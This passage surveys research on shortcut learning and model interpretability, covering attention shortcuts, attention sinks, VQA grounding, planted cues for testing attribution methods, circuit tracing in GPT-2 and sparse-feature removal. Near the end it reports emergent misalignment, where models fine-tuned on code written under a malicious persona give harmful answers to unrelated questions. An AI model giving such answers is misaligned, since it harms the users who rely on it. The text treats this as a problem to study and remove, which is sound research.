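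Bai and colleagues compare the mask to the treatment in a medical trial, where random assignment gives an unbiased estimate. To get such an estimate, the network would have to be trained on texts combined with random masks. In ordinary training, the attention layer selects each mask after processing the text, so the selection may depend on the label. They compare this to studying the health effects of uranium mining by looking at miners, who tend to be stronger than other people before they start and might live as long as anyone else even if the work is harmful. In the network, the later layers learn that certain masks go with certain labels, which leads the attention layer to select those masks even more consistently.

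To demonstrate the effect, Bai and colleagues trained networks to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. The attention layer calculated its weights from the whole review, but it could assign them only to the first five tokens and to four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which appeared in every review and carried no information about the film. The researchers combined the weighted vectors either by adding them (pooling) or with a small trainable network called an RCNN, which takes account of position.

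With pooling, the four meaningless tokens received 68.3% of the weight for positive reviews and 93.5% for negative ones. Equal weights on all nine tokens would have given them 44%. "A" received 68.0% for positive reviews but only 0.1% for negative ones, where "B", "C" and "D" shared almost all the weight. Bai and colleagues suggest that "A" came to mean "positive" because its vector, which they took from an existing collection, was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

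We can see how biased the later layers' estimate becomes by treating each token's weight as the probability that the network passes only that token to them. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a review for which the network passes "A" has a probability of 68.0/68.1, or about 99.9%, of being positive. With random masks, the probability would be 50%, because "A" appears in every review.

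The experiment's design strongly encouraged this result. The first five words of a review rarely reveal its verdict, while the attention layer had access to the whole review and could pass that information on only through the attention weights. The experiment therefore shows that combinatorial shortcuts can arise, but not how common they are in networks where attention can give weight to any word.

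This case also separates two claims that were often conflated in the 2019 debate: that attention weights affect a model's predictions, and that the highlighted tokens explain those predictions. Shuffling the weights in this network should change its predictions drastically, since the weights encode the answer. By Jain and Wallace's test, that would count in favour of attention as an explanation, yet the highlighted tokens explain nothing. The attention layer could even have set the weights based on the words that express the reviewer's opinion. The map would then look like evidence of a shortcut even though the network had relied on the intended content.

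A similar effect could have inflated the scores of Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model. The weights it received came from a network that had read each text in context, so their pattern might have revealed the label in addition to marking the important words. Comparing the simple model with one that received the same weights but no usable words would show how much of the score came from the pattern.

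### Two remedies

Random attention pretraining follows from the comparison with a medical trial. It first trains the later layers with random masks, so these layers cannot learn to associate particular masks with labels. It then freezes them and trains only the attention layer. Because the later layers no longer change, they cannot learn to read labels encoded in the masks that the attention layer produces.

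The other remedy, weighting, leaves the masks alone and changes how much each training example counts. The factor is

$$w=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)}$$

where P(y|m) is the probability of the label given the mask alone, which a separate classifier estimates during training. In the example above, a positive review for which the network shows "A" would get a factor of about 0.5, and a negative one a factor of about 340. The few exceptions would then count as much in total as the many typical cases, and "A" would no longer predict the label. The method requires a good estimate of P(y|m), and the proof assumes that the text affects the choice of mask only through the label. Factors as large as 340 could also make training unstable. The table shows how much attention the four meaningless tokens received.

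| Encoder and type of review | Ordinary training | Random pretraining | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, positive | 68.3% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Pooling, negative | 93.5% | 20.6% | 6.7% |
| RCNN, positive | 17.0% | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| RCNN, negative | 85.2% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

Bai and colleagues emphasise that these tokens received much less attention overall, but the difference in attention between positive and negative reviews better indicates a code. Weighting nearly eliminated this difference for both encoders, although with the RCNN the tokens received slightly more attention for positive reviews than before. Random pretraining reduced the total attention to the tokens but left a clear difference. With pooling, "C" alone received 2.3% of the weight for positive reviews and 20.2% for negative ones.

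They also tested the remedies on L2X, a method that explains another model by selecting a few words or pixels. The score is how often the explained model produces the same output from the selection alone as from the complete input. L2X selected 10 words from IMDB reviews, 5 from Yelp reviews, 25 pixels from handwritten digits (MNIST) and 64 from pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Method | IMDB | Yelp | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
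|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| L2X, told the model's output | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| The same with random pretraining | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| The same with weighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |

On IMDB, giving L2X the model's output reduced the score to chance. L2X learns its selections together with a network of its own, and the selected words had apparently become a code that worked for that network but not for the model being explained. They included "and" and rare words that the system had replaced with a marker for unknown words. Both remedies more than reversed the drop on IMDB, but random pretraining failed on MNIST. Bai and colleagues point out that a few random words often reveal whether a review is favourable, while a few random pixels rarely reveal a digit, so on MNIST the later layers learn little from random masks.

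Even a score of 99% doesn't show that the selection explains the original decision. A method given the answer "positive" can pick the only ten favourable words in a mixed review. The model will then predict "positive" again, whether or not those words were decisive in the full text.

### Attention sinks

Large language models also put much of their attention on tokens that carry no information about the text, but usually for a different reason. These tokens are the attention sinks described earlier. The most common is the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the first token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B. They count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token an average weight above 0.3, and about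 80% of that model's heads met that threshold.

Part of the explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to what that head does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the first token as a place to dump the unused weight. The first token suits this role because it is always there and every token can attend to it, as each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that attention therefore never updates it with information from other tokens.

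Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The first token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head adds very little to the model's calculations when it puts a large weight on the first token.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that idle heads, which put most of their attention on the first token, are useful because they limit how much information mixes between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers would make the tokens' vectors almost indistinguishable. When one word in a prompt was changed from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the marker at the start of the prompt. The paper's theory also correctly predicted that these attention sinks would be stronger in larger models and in models trained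 on longer texts.

Other explanations remain open. Besides the idea of unused weight, *Attention Sink in Transformers* reviews accounts based on unusually large activations, a built-in bias and the geometry of the vectors. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent evidence that sinks can encode structured information about the whole input, which fits the earlier results from Gemma-4.

Leaving the first token out of an attention map and rescaling the other weights can make an inactive head look active. Suppose a head gives 99% of its weight to the first token, 0.8% to a comma and 0.2% to everything else. After rescaling, the comma has 80% of the weight, and a reader could mistake this for a punctuation shortcut like the one in the review example. A rescaled map should at least include the sink's weight before rescaling and the size of the value vectors.

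In models that take images, sinks also form on patches with little information. According to *BOS Summary*, some come from the part of the model that first processes the image and others arise later, in the language model. A bright spot on an empty patch of sky could therefore be a sink, so it doesn't by itself show that the model relies on the background. Covering the patch is a better test, but a different answer wouldn't prove that the patch had supplied content, because removing a sink can change how information spreads between all the other tokens, as it did in Gemma 7B. Replacing the patch with another piece of sky would be a useful comparison, since that might leave the sink in place.

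### Training models to look where people look

If a model relies on the wrong part of an image, developers could try to correct it by showing it where people look. Two methods from 2019 did this for visual question answering, where a model may learn to answer from the question alone. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) investigated why these methods seemed to work.

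Both methods adjust gradients, not attention weights. They measure how sensitive an answer a is to a region v_i of the image by

$$S(a,v_i)=\big(\nabla_{v_i}P(a\mid I,Q)\big)^{\top}\mathbf{1}$$

which adds up how steeply the probability of the answer would change with each number that describes the region, given the image I and the question Q. HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) penalises the model when its ranking of the regions by sensitivity differs from a ranking based on human attention maps. SCR (Self Critical Reasoning) only divides the regions into important and unimportant ones. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

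The sensitivity measure can also miss important regions, because positive and negative slopes can cancel out. A region with slopes of +5 and −5 gets a sensitivity of 0 even though the answer depends strongly on it.

The standard test was VQA-CPv2, which changes how common each answer is between training and testing. For example, if most bananas in the training data are yellow, most in the test might be green. A model that has learned the usual answer to each type of question should do badly on the test. UpDn, the model that Shrestha and colleagues used, scored 84.0% on the training data but only 40.1% on the test. Both methods raised the test score by eight or nine points, apparently because the model had started using the right parts of the image.

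Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In others they assigned random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs on VQA-CPv2 and on VQAv2, where each answer is about as common in training as in testing.

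| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CPv2, the human regions changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. The versions also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of around 90%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training helped by making the model rely less on the usual answers. Accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and accuracy also fell on VQAv2, where the usual answers still help.

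To test this explanation, they replaced the regions with a penalty that pushes the probability of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. For a correct answer with probability p, the combined loss is

$$-\log p-\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when p is 50%. The penalty therefore discourages confidence and contains no information about the image. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on VQA-CPv2, about as good as HINT and SCR. It works much like the remedy for gradient starvation that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed.

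The human regions may still have had some effect. With HINT, the VQAv2 score fell by 3.1 points with human regions but by about 5 with random ones. Models trained on human regions were also better than the other versions at basing correct answers on relevant parts of the image, but 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were still most sensitive to a region outside the three most relevant ones. The experiment shows that a higher VQA-CPv2 score does not necessarily mean better use of the image.

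### Tests that require the right region

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, trace part of the problem to the tests. They call an answer visually grounded if the model infers it from the relevant parts of the image. A test that requires grounding should have almost no questions that a model can answer correctly without it, so they counted the correct answers that weren't grounded on four tests with altered answer frequencies.

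On GQA-CP-large and GQA-OOD, two tests built from the GQA dataset, 64% to 68% of the correct answers from UpDn (2018) and LXMERT (2019) were badly grounded. On VQA-CPv2, the figures were 72% for UpDn and 78% for LXMERT. The VQA-CPv2 figures are less certain, since the counts add up to more correct answers than the reported accuracy allows, perhaps because the benchmark gives partial credit. Either way, changing the answer frequencies had not removed enough of the shortcuts.

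If models can pass VQA-CPv2 without using the right region, a method could improve their use of the image without raising their scores. The equal scores in the experiment with random regions therefore don't prove that human guidance is useless, though Shrestha and colleagues' finding that the original gains came from something else still stands.

Reich and Schultz built a test, GQA-AUG, by changing the relevant object while keeping the question. If the question asks which animal is in the picture and the answer is "cat", they alter the object's description so that the answer becomes "dog" or "bird". This is a crossed test, because the rest of the scene and the usual answers still point to the original answer. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original questions to 16.3% on the altered ones, and it gave correct but badly grounded answers to only 3.7% of the altered questions. A system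 with hand-written rules for looking up the relevant object scored 81.2%.

The drop doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts alone, because the original and altered questions differ in the quality of the input as well as in the conflict between cue and content. The models received vectors describing each object's name, attributes and location, not pictures. Reich and Schultz made sure that these descriptions supported the new answers to the altered questions, but the original descriptions could be wrong or incomplete. This probably explains why the rule-based system scored only 39.1% on the original questions.

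Better input during training helped a great deal. Reich and Schultz retrained UpDn on descriptions corrected to always include accurate information about the relevant objects, without changing how common the answers were. Its score on the altered questions rose to 64.4%, and three other models improved to between 58.7% and 63.9%. Models may learn to ignore the relevant region partly because it is often unreliable in the training data, and directing their attention to that region would not solve this problem.

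These models are much older and smaller than current vision-language models, but the current ones can also fail when the object and the scene conflict, as Lan and colleagues found by replacing objects in pictures. Attention sinks would complicate training the newer models' attention weights on human maps. People have no reason to look at an empty patch of sky, so the training would push weight away from a sink there and might disturb the heads that use it to stay idle. *BOS Summary* nevertheless describes sinks as a plausible place to intervene to improve the use of images. Any gain from such training would need to be compared with that of a second model trained on random maps, the control that Shrestha and colleagues used, and checked with a test in which changing the relevant object changes the correct answer.

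## Planted cues: which explanation methods find them

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, and for an ordinary model nobody knows which is right. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review sentence that BERT, an early transformer for text, classified by sentiment. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, two ranked it as the least important, and another placed it in between. A developer checking whether the model relied on people's names could have found support for either answer.

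*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that explanation methods that do well on other measures often fail to find the tokens people mark as evidence. Either the method is wrong about the model, or the model doesn't use the evidence people would use, so human markings alone don't show which methods are accurate.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity with a planted cue, a shortcut they deliberately add to the training data so that they know the right explanation. In the review example, they might add a meaningless token such as "#1" to some favourable reviews. If they can show that the trained model follows this token, a correct explanation of its answers has to highlight it.

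### Cues in text

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. To make each new example, they took an existing text, chose a label at random and inserted special tokens that indicated that label. The tokens were new to the models' vocabulary, so the models had no earlier associations with them. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger.

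The tests used three kinds of cue. A single token, #0 or #1, indicates the label directly. A token in context indicates the label only if another special token is also present. In an ordered pair, both #0 and #1 appear, and the label depends on which comes first. The two-token cues resemble ratings such as "3 out of 10", which BERT models learn to use in film reviews even though the 3 alone is little help in predicting the label.

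Two checks establish that a model relies on the cue. On a test set in which every text contains the cue, the model should score close to 100%, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Because the labels are random, the text contradicts the cue in about half of the examples, so a model can get them all right only by following the cue. The models trained with planted cues scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary texts, the planted cues reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

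The checks are less conclusive for two-token cues. A model that followed #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would also score 100%, because the context token appears in every test example. An attribution method that highlighted only #0 or #1 would then correctly identify what the model used, but would get only half the credit. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this rule by also putting one of the two tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label. Testing the models on such texts would show whether they had avoided the rule.

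A model doesn't always learn a cue that experimenters plant. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired target sounds with irrelevant background sounds during training. Removing the background significantly reduced performance for four pairs, such as birds with wind. But for dogs paired with clocks, there was no evidence that the model had learned to use the clock, so an explanation that left it out would have been correct.

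Bastings and colleagues scored attribution methods by whether they ranked the cue tokens at the top. If the cue has k tokens, the precision is the average share of them among the k highest-ranked tokens of each text x in the test set D:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{cue}_k(x)|}{k}$$

The other metric, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find every token of the cue. A method that ranks one token of a pair first and the other 13th has a precision of 50% and a rank of 13.

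They compared four types of method. The simplest uses the gradient of the model's output f with respect to a token's vector x_i, which is a list of slopes, and reduces it to a single score such as its length. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in x_i and adds up the results. Integrated gradients does something similar but averages the gradient over m steps between a baseline b, which stands for missing information, and the actual input:

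$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}f\Big(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

The averaging is meant to help when a confident model's slopes are close to zero at the input itself. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. The table gives each method's precision on IMDB for BERT and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Integrated gradients used a marker for an unknown or masked word as its baseline, and LIME used 3,000 altered versions of each review.

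| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 100% | 50% | 52% | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 35% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 71% | 79% | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| LIME | 100% | 66% | 80% | 99% | 77% | 71% |

All four methods found the single token in the LSTM every time, but gradient times input found only 35% of the tokens when the cue needed a context. A method that always finds the simplest cue can therefore miss a slightly more complicated one. The best method also depends on the model. Gradient length was easily the best for BERT but typically found only about half of a two-token cue in the LSTM.

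Settings that users might consider minor had large effects. For single tokens in BERT, integrated gradients had a precision of 79% on SST2 and 28% on IMDB with a padding token as the baseline, and 71% and 99% with a masking token. Increasing its number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. But using 1,000 altered reviews instead of 100 raised LIME's precision on ordered pairs in BERT from 44% to 70% on IMDB.

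Averaging the slopes instead of taking their length reduced BERT's precision to between 34% and 46%, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel out, as they can in the sensitivity measure of HINT and SCR.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple combinations of tokens in BERT. All results come from one training run per model, and there is no reason to expect the same ranking of methods in a current language model.

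### Cues in images

The special tokens are easy to recognise once a method highlights them, because they have no other meaning. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder situation, in which an engineer receives a network that uses a hospital tag to help detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and doesn't suspect the tag.

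They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue accompanied only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x_{\text{cue}})=j\mid f(x)\neq j\big)$$

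f(x) is the network's answer for the original image, x_cue is the same image with the cue added, and j is the class paired with the cue in training. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as a "spurious model", and one with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. The score directly tests reliance on the cue, since nothing else in the image changes.

Three measures then score how visually similar attribution maps are, on a scale where random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 is high. The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map for an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, so it should be high. The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps for images without the cue. If it is high, someone who has only such images will not notice that anything is wrong. The false-alarm measure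 compares the two models' maps for images with the cue, and a variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one. Both should be low because the normal model doesn't rely on the cue. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
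| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model didn't. In the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map was closer to the ideal map (similarity 0.76) than the spurious model's was (0.71). Part of the similarity may come from large areas that are blank in both the model's map and the ideal one. Even so, a map that highlights a tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

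Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. The evidence is less clear, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' own guide. The maps of the two models did look different. But an engineer who has only one model can't make this comparison, and a difference on images without the tag can't identify the tag. It would also help to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

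The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when users tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but it did not detect the blur. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a spurious model, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue. This was true for every cue, but the user had to start from an image with the cue.

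In another study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
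|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only people who rejected the spurious model were those who knew about the possible cues and were given TCAV explanations. The others' median rating of the model was 3 with SmoothGrad or TCAV, one point lower than with no explanation, but a rating of 3 would not keep a defective model out of a hospital. For attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an image that contains the suspected cue and explaining the score of the class associated with that cue, which requires suspecting the right cue.

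### An actor's name inside GPT-2

Attribution to the input doesn't show how a network turns a cue into an answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced this process in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They replaced actors' names in some IMDB reviews so that one arbitrarily chosen actor ("Good") appeared only in positive reviews and another ("Bad") only in negative ones. They then inserted these names into about 10,000 test reviews, cut to two sentences each.

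When 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on the test reviews was as follows, averaged over four pairs of actors.

| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Names that contradicted the review cut accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones. The paper gives the share of training reviews with a planted cue as "0.03% (i.e. 72 reviews)", but 72 of 24,862 is 0.29%, so 0.03% is evidently a mistake for 0.3%.

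When names appeared in 1% of the reviews, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews with a Good actor. Eshuijs and colleagues state that 0.1% already has a significant impact, but at that frequency the Good actor reduced accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than one point for the others. Also at 0.1%, names that matched the sentiment only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by four points on reviews that contradicted the cue.

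To find the parts of the network responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that controls which later components receive the replaced activation. This separates a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components. They ran the model on positive reviews with the Bad actor, then on the same reviews with a neutral name of the same length and gender. Finally, they ran it on the original reviews again while substituting one component's activation from the neutral version. For any activation z, they measured how much it favours one label over the other:

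$$LD(z)=z\cdot(W_u[A]-W_u[B])$$

W_u[A] and W_u[B] are the vectors with which the model scores the two possible answers, A for negative and B for positive.

The largest direct effect came from attention head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last layer), followed by 10.10 and 10.6. Eshuijs and colleagues call these Label Heads. Head 11.2 gave the planted name more attention weight than neutral names and produced a larger label difference from it. Another round of patching traced the information mainly to the first MLP layer, which processes each position separately, without attention. This layer apparently adds actor-specific information at the name's position, and the Label Heads copy it to the last position, where the model gives its answer.

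To test whether this circuit was enough to produce the shortcut, they put a neutral name in each review and replaced only the circuit's activations with those from the version naming the Bad actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the review itself contained the Bad actor's name. By their calculation, the circuit restored 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% of the opposite effect on negative ones, so the rest must pass through other parts of the network.

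The name is better described as one strong contribution to the model's final decision than as an early decision, because the Label Heads write to the last position in the final layers, when the rest of the review is available too. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model reaches a decision before it has processed the complete review. They are right in the sense that the label information at the name's position doesn't depend on what follows, since a token in GPT-2 can't receive information from later tokens.

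The most important heads also differ between models. In copies trained with other actors or frequencies, they included 9.8, 10.0 and 11.6, but were always in the last few layers. With rarer names, the effect was spread over more components. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly found that where an image network encodes a cue depends on the dataset and the architecture. A repair that targets particular layers or heads therefore requires a new search in each model.

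### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output at the last position T clearly favours one label, and calculates what each token contributes through them:

$$\text{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in H}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot LD\big(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\big)$$

H is the set of selected heads, A is the attention weight from the last position to token i, and x_i is the token's vector before layer l. The matrix W_VO converts that vector into what the head would pass on if it gave the token all its attention. For example, a head might give a name a weight of 0.4 and a comma a weight of 0.5. If the name would favour "negative" by 5 at full attention and the comma by 0.1, multiplying by the weights gives scores of 2 and 0.05. Using HTA therefore avoids mistaking a large weight for a large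 contribution.

The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients by how well their scores separated the Bad actor's name from neutral names in 1,000 reviews. HTA and LIME ranked the planted name above neutral ones more reliably than integrated gradients did. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups, so it would be easier to choose a threshold without knowing the cue. It also needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME needs at least 1,000. However, the researchers designed HTA after studying how this model processes planted names, so a test on such names favours it.

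On reviews without planted names, HTA highlighted the naturally occurring rating "4/10", which the other two methods barely highlighted. It scored the "10" highest because the rating is complete only at that point. This is a weakness, because if a model combines the meaning of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA will highlight the full stop and the map will wrongly suggest a punctuation shortcut.

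Disabling the heads that HTA selects can also reduce the shortcut's effect. It cut the average accuracy loss on contradicting reviews from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by at most 0.6 points. The Bad actor's effect on positive reviews fell from about 20 points to less than one, but the Good actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points, down from 41. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

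### Removing a cue through sparse features

An attention head usually has several functions, so disabling it can remove more than the cue. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express an activation x as a sum of a few features out of a very large set:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each v_i is a direction that ideally has one recognisable meaning, f_i is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε is the part the features don't capture.

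Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a cue from a classifier built on the language model Pythia-70M. The classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that most influence the classifier by estimating how its output would change if each were set to zero. A person then looks at what these features respond to and switches off those irrelevant to the task. The method depends on that person's judgement because the training data has no examples that separate gender from profession.

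The table shows results on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. The gender column gives how often the classifier's answer matched the one gender would suggest, so 50% means no reliance on gender. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
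| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Best neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did much better than removing individual neurons, even though the researchers chose those neurons using balanced data. After some retraining, the classifier was nearly as good as one that never had the shortcut. Gender is a more realistic cue than a special token, since names, pronouns and many other words convey it.

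*SAEBench* (2025) automates this experiment as a test of sparse autoencoders, and scores the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A_{\text{removed}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{original}}}$$

Calculated from the profession accuracies above, the score would be 26.6/31.1, or 0.86, for SHIFT without retraining and 0.44 for removing neurons. *Aligned Training* (2026) ran the test on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Its improved method for training the autoencoder gave consistently higher scores on Pythia, so the score depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

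*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also reports that autoencoders specialised for the subject raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. But it chose the features using balanced data instead of a person's judgement, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, and a developer who had balanced data could train on it directly.

The weak point is choosing which sparse autoencoder features to switch off. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides images by whether they contain the cue and switches off the features that are more active, on average, when it is present. This requires labels for the cue but no human judge. The comparison can also select a feature that responds to something that merely accompanies the intended concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how a feature that seems to represent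 reasoning may respond only to words such as "wait", which are common in written reasoning.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses another model to judge whether a feature is a spurious cue. In the paper's training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain. The judging model receives X-rays marked to show where a feature is most active, and rates the feature from 0 (evidence of the disease) to 10 (a spurious cue). But the judging model's instructions mention the chest drains and list other typical cues, so the experiment tests whether it can recognise a cue that is already suspected, much like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues told what to expect.

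### Larger models and unlabelled cues

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) tried, without using labels, to remove an unwanted factor from a much larger, 32-billion-parameter coding model. The training examples contained insecure code that another model had written when told to act like a malicious programmer. Models fine-tuned on such code can give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In earlier work, this didn't happen when the same code had a stated educational purpose. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore treat the malicious persona as a shortcut that accompanies the coding task.

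They object to switching off the persona's direction in the activations, because the original model may also need it for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix, described by an output direction u and an input direction v. It then starts again and removes that pattern from every gradient g:

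$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The method assumes that the persona pushes all the examples in the same direction and more strongly than the task does, while the task consists of many different parts. Under these assumptions, and with enough data, the overlap between the pattern it finds and the real one is at least

$$1-\frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar{\alpha}_S\sqrt{r_T}}$$

where μ_T is the average effect of the task on the weights, α_S the strength of the persona and r_T the number of equally strong parts in the task. If the persona is ten times as strong as the task and the task has 25 parts, the overlap is at least 0.96. If they are equally strong and the task has four parts, the guarantee is 0.

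GRASP removed all the measured misalignment from the 32-billion-parameter model while keeping 98% of its performance on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The results suggest that a developer can sometimes block a strong cue before identifying it. However, the guarantee doesn't cover weak cues, like an actor's name in a few reviews. The strongest pattern could also be part of the task, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting it before removing it.

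### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues are usually easier to find than natural ones. A planted token or tag has a definite position and no legitimate role, whereas a natural cue may be spread over many words or overlap with the intended content. In a favourable film review, for example, "brilliant" is evidence of the reviewer's opinion, but the name of a well-liked director could be either evidence or a shortcut. Planted cues are also often perfect predictors, so a model tends to rely on them more than on weak natural correlations.

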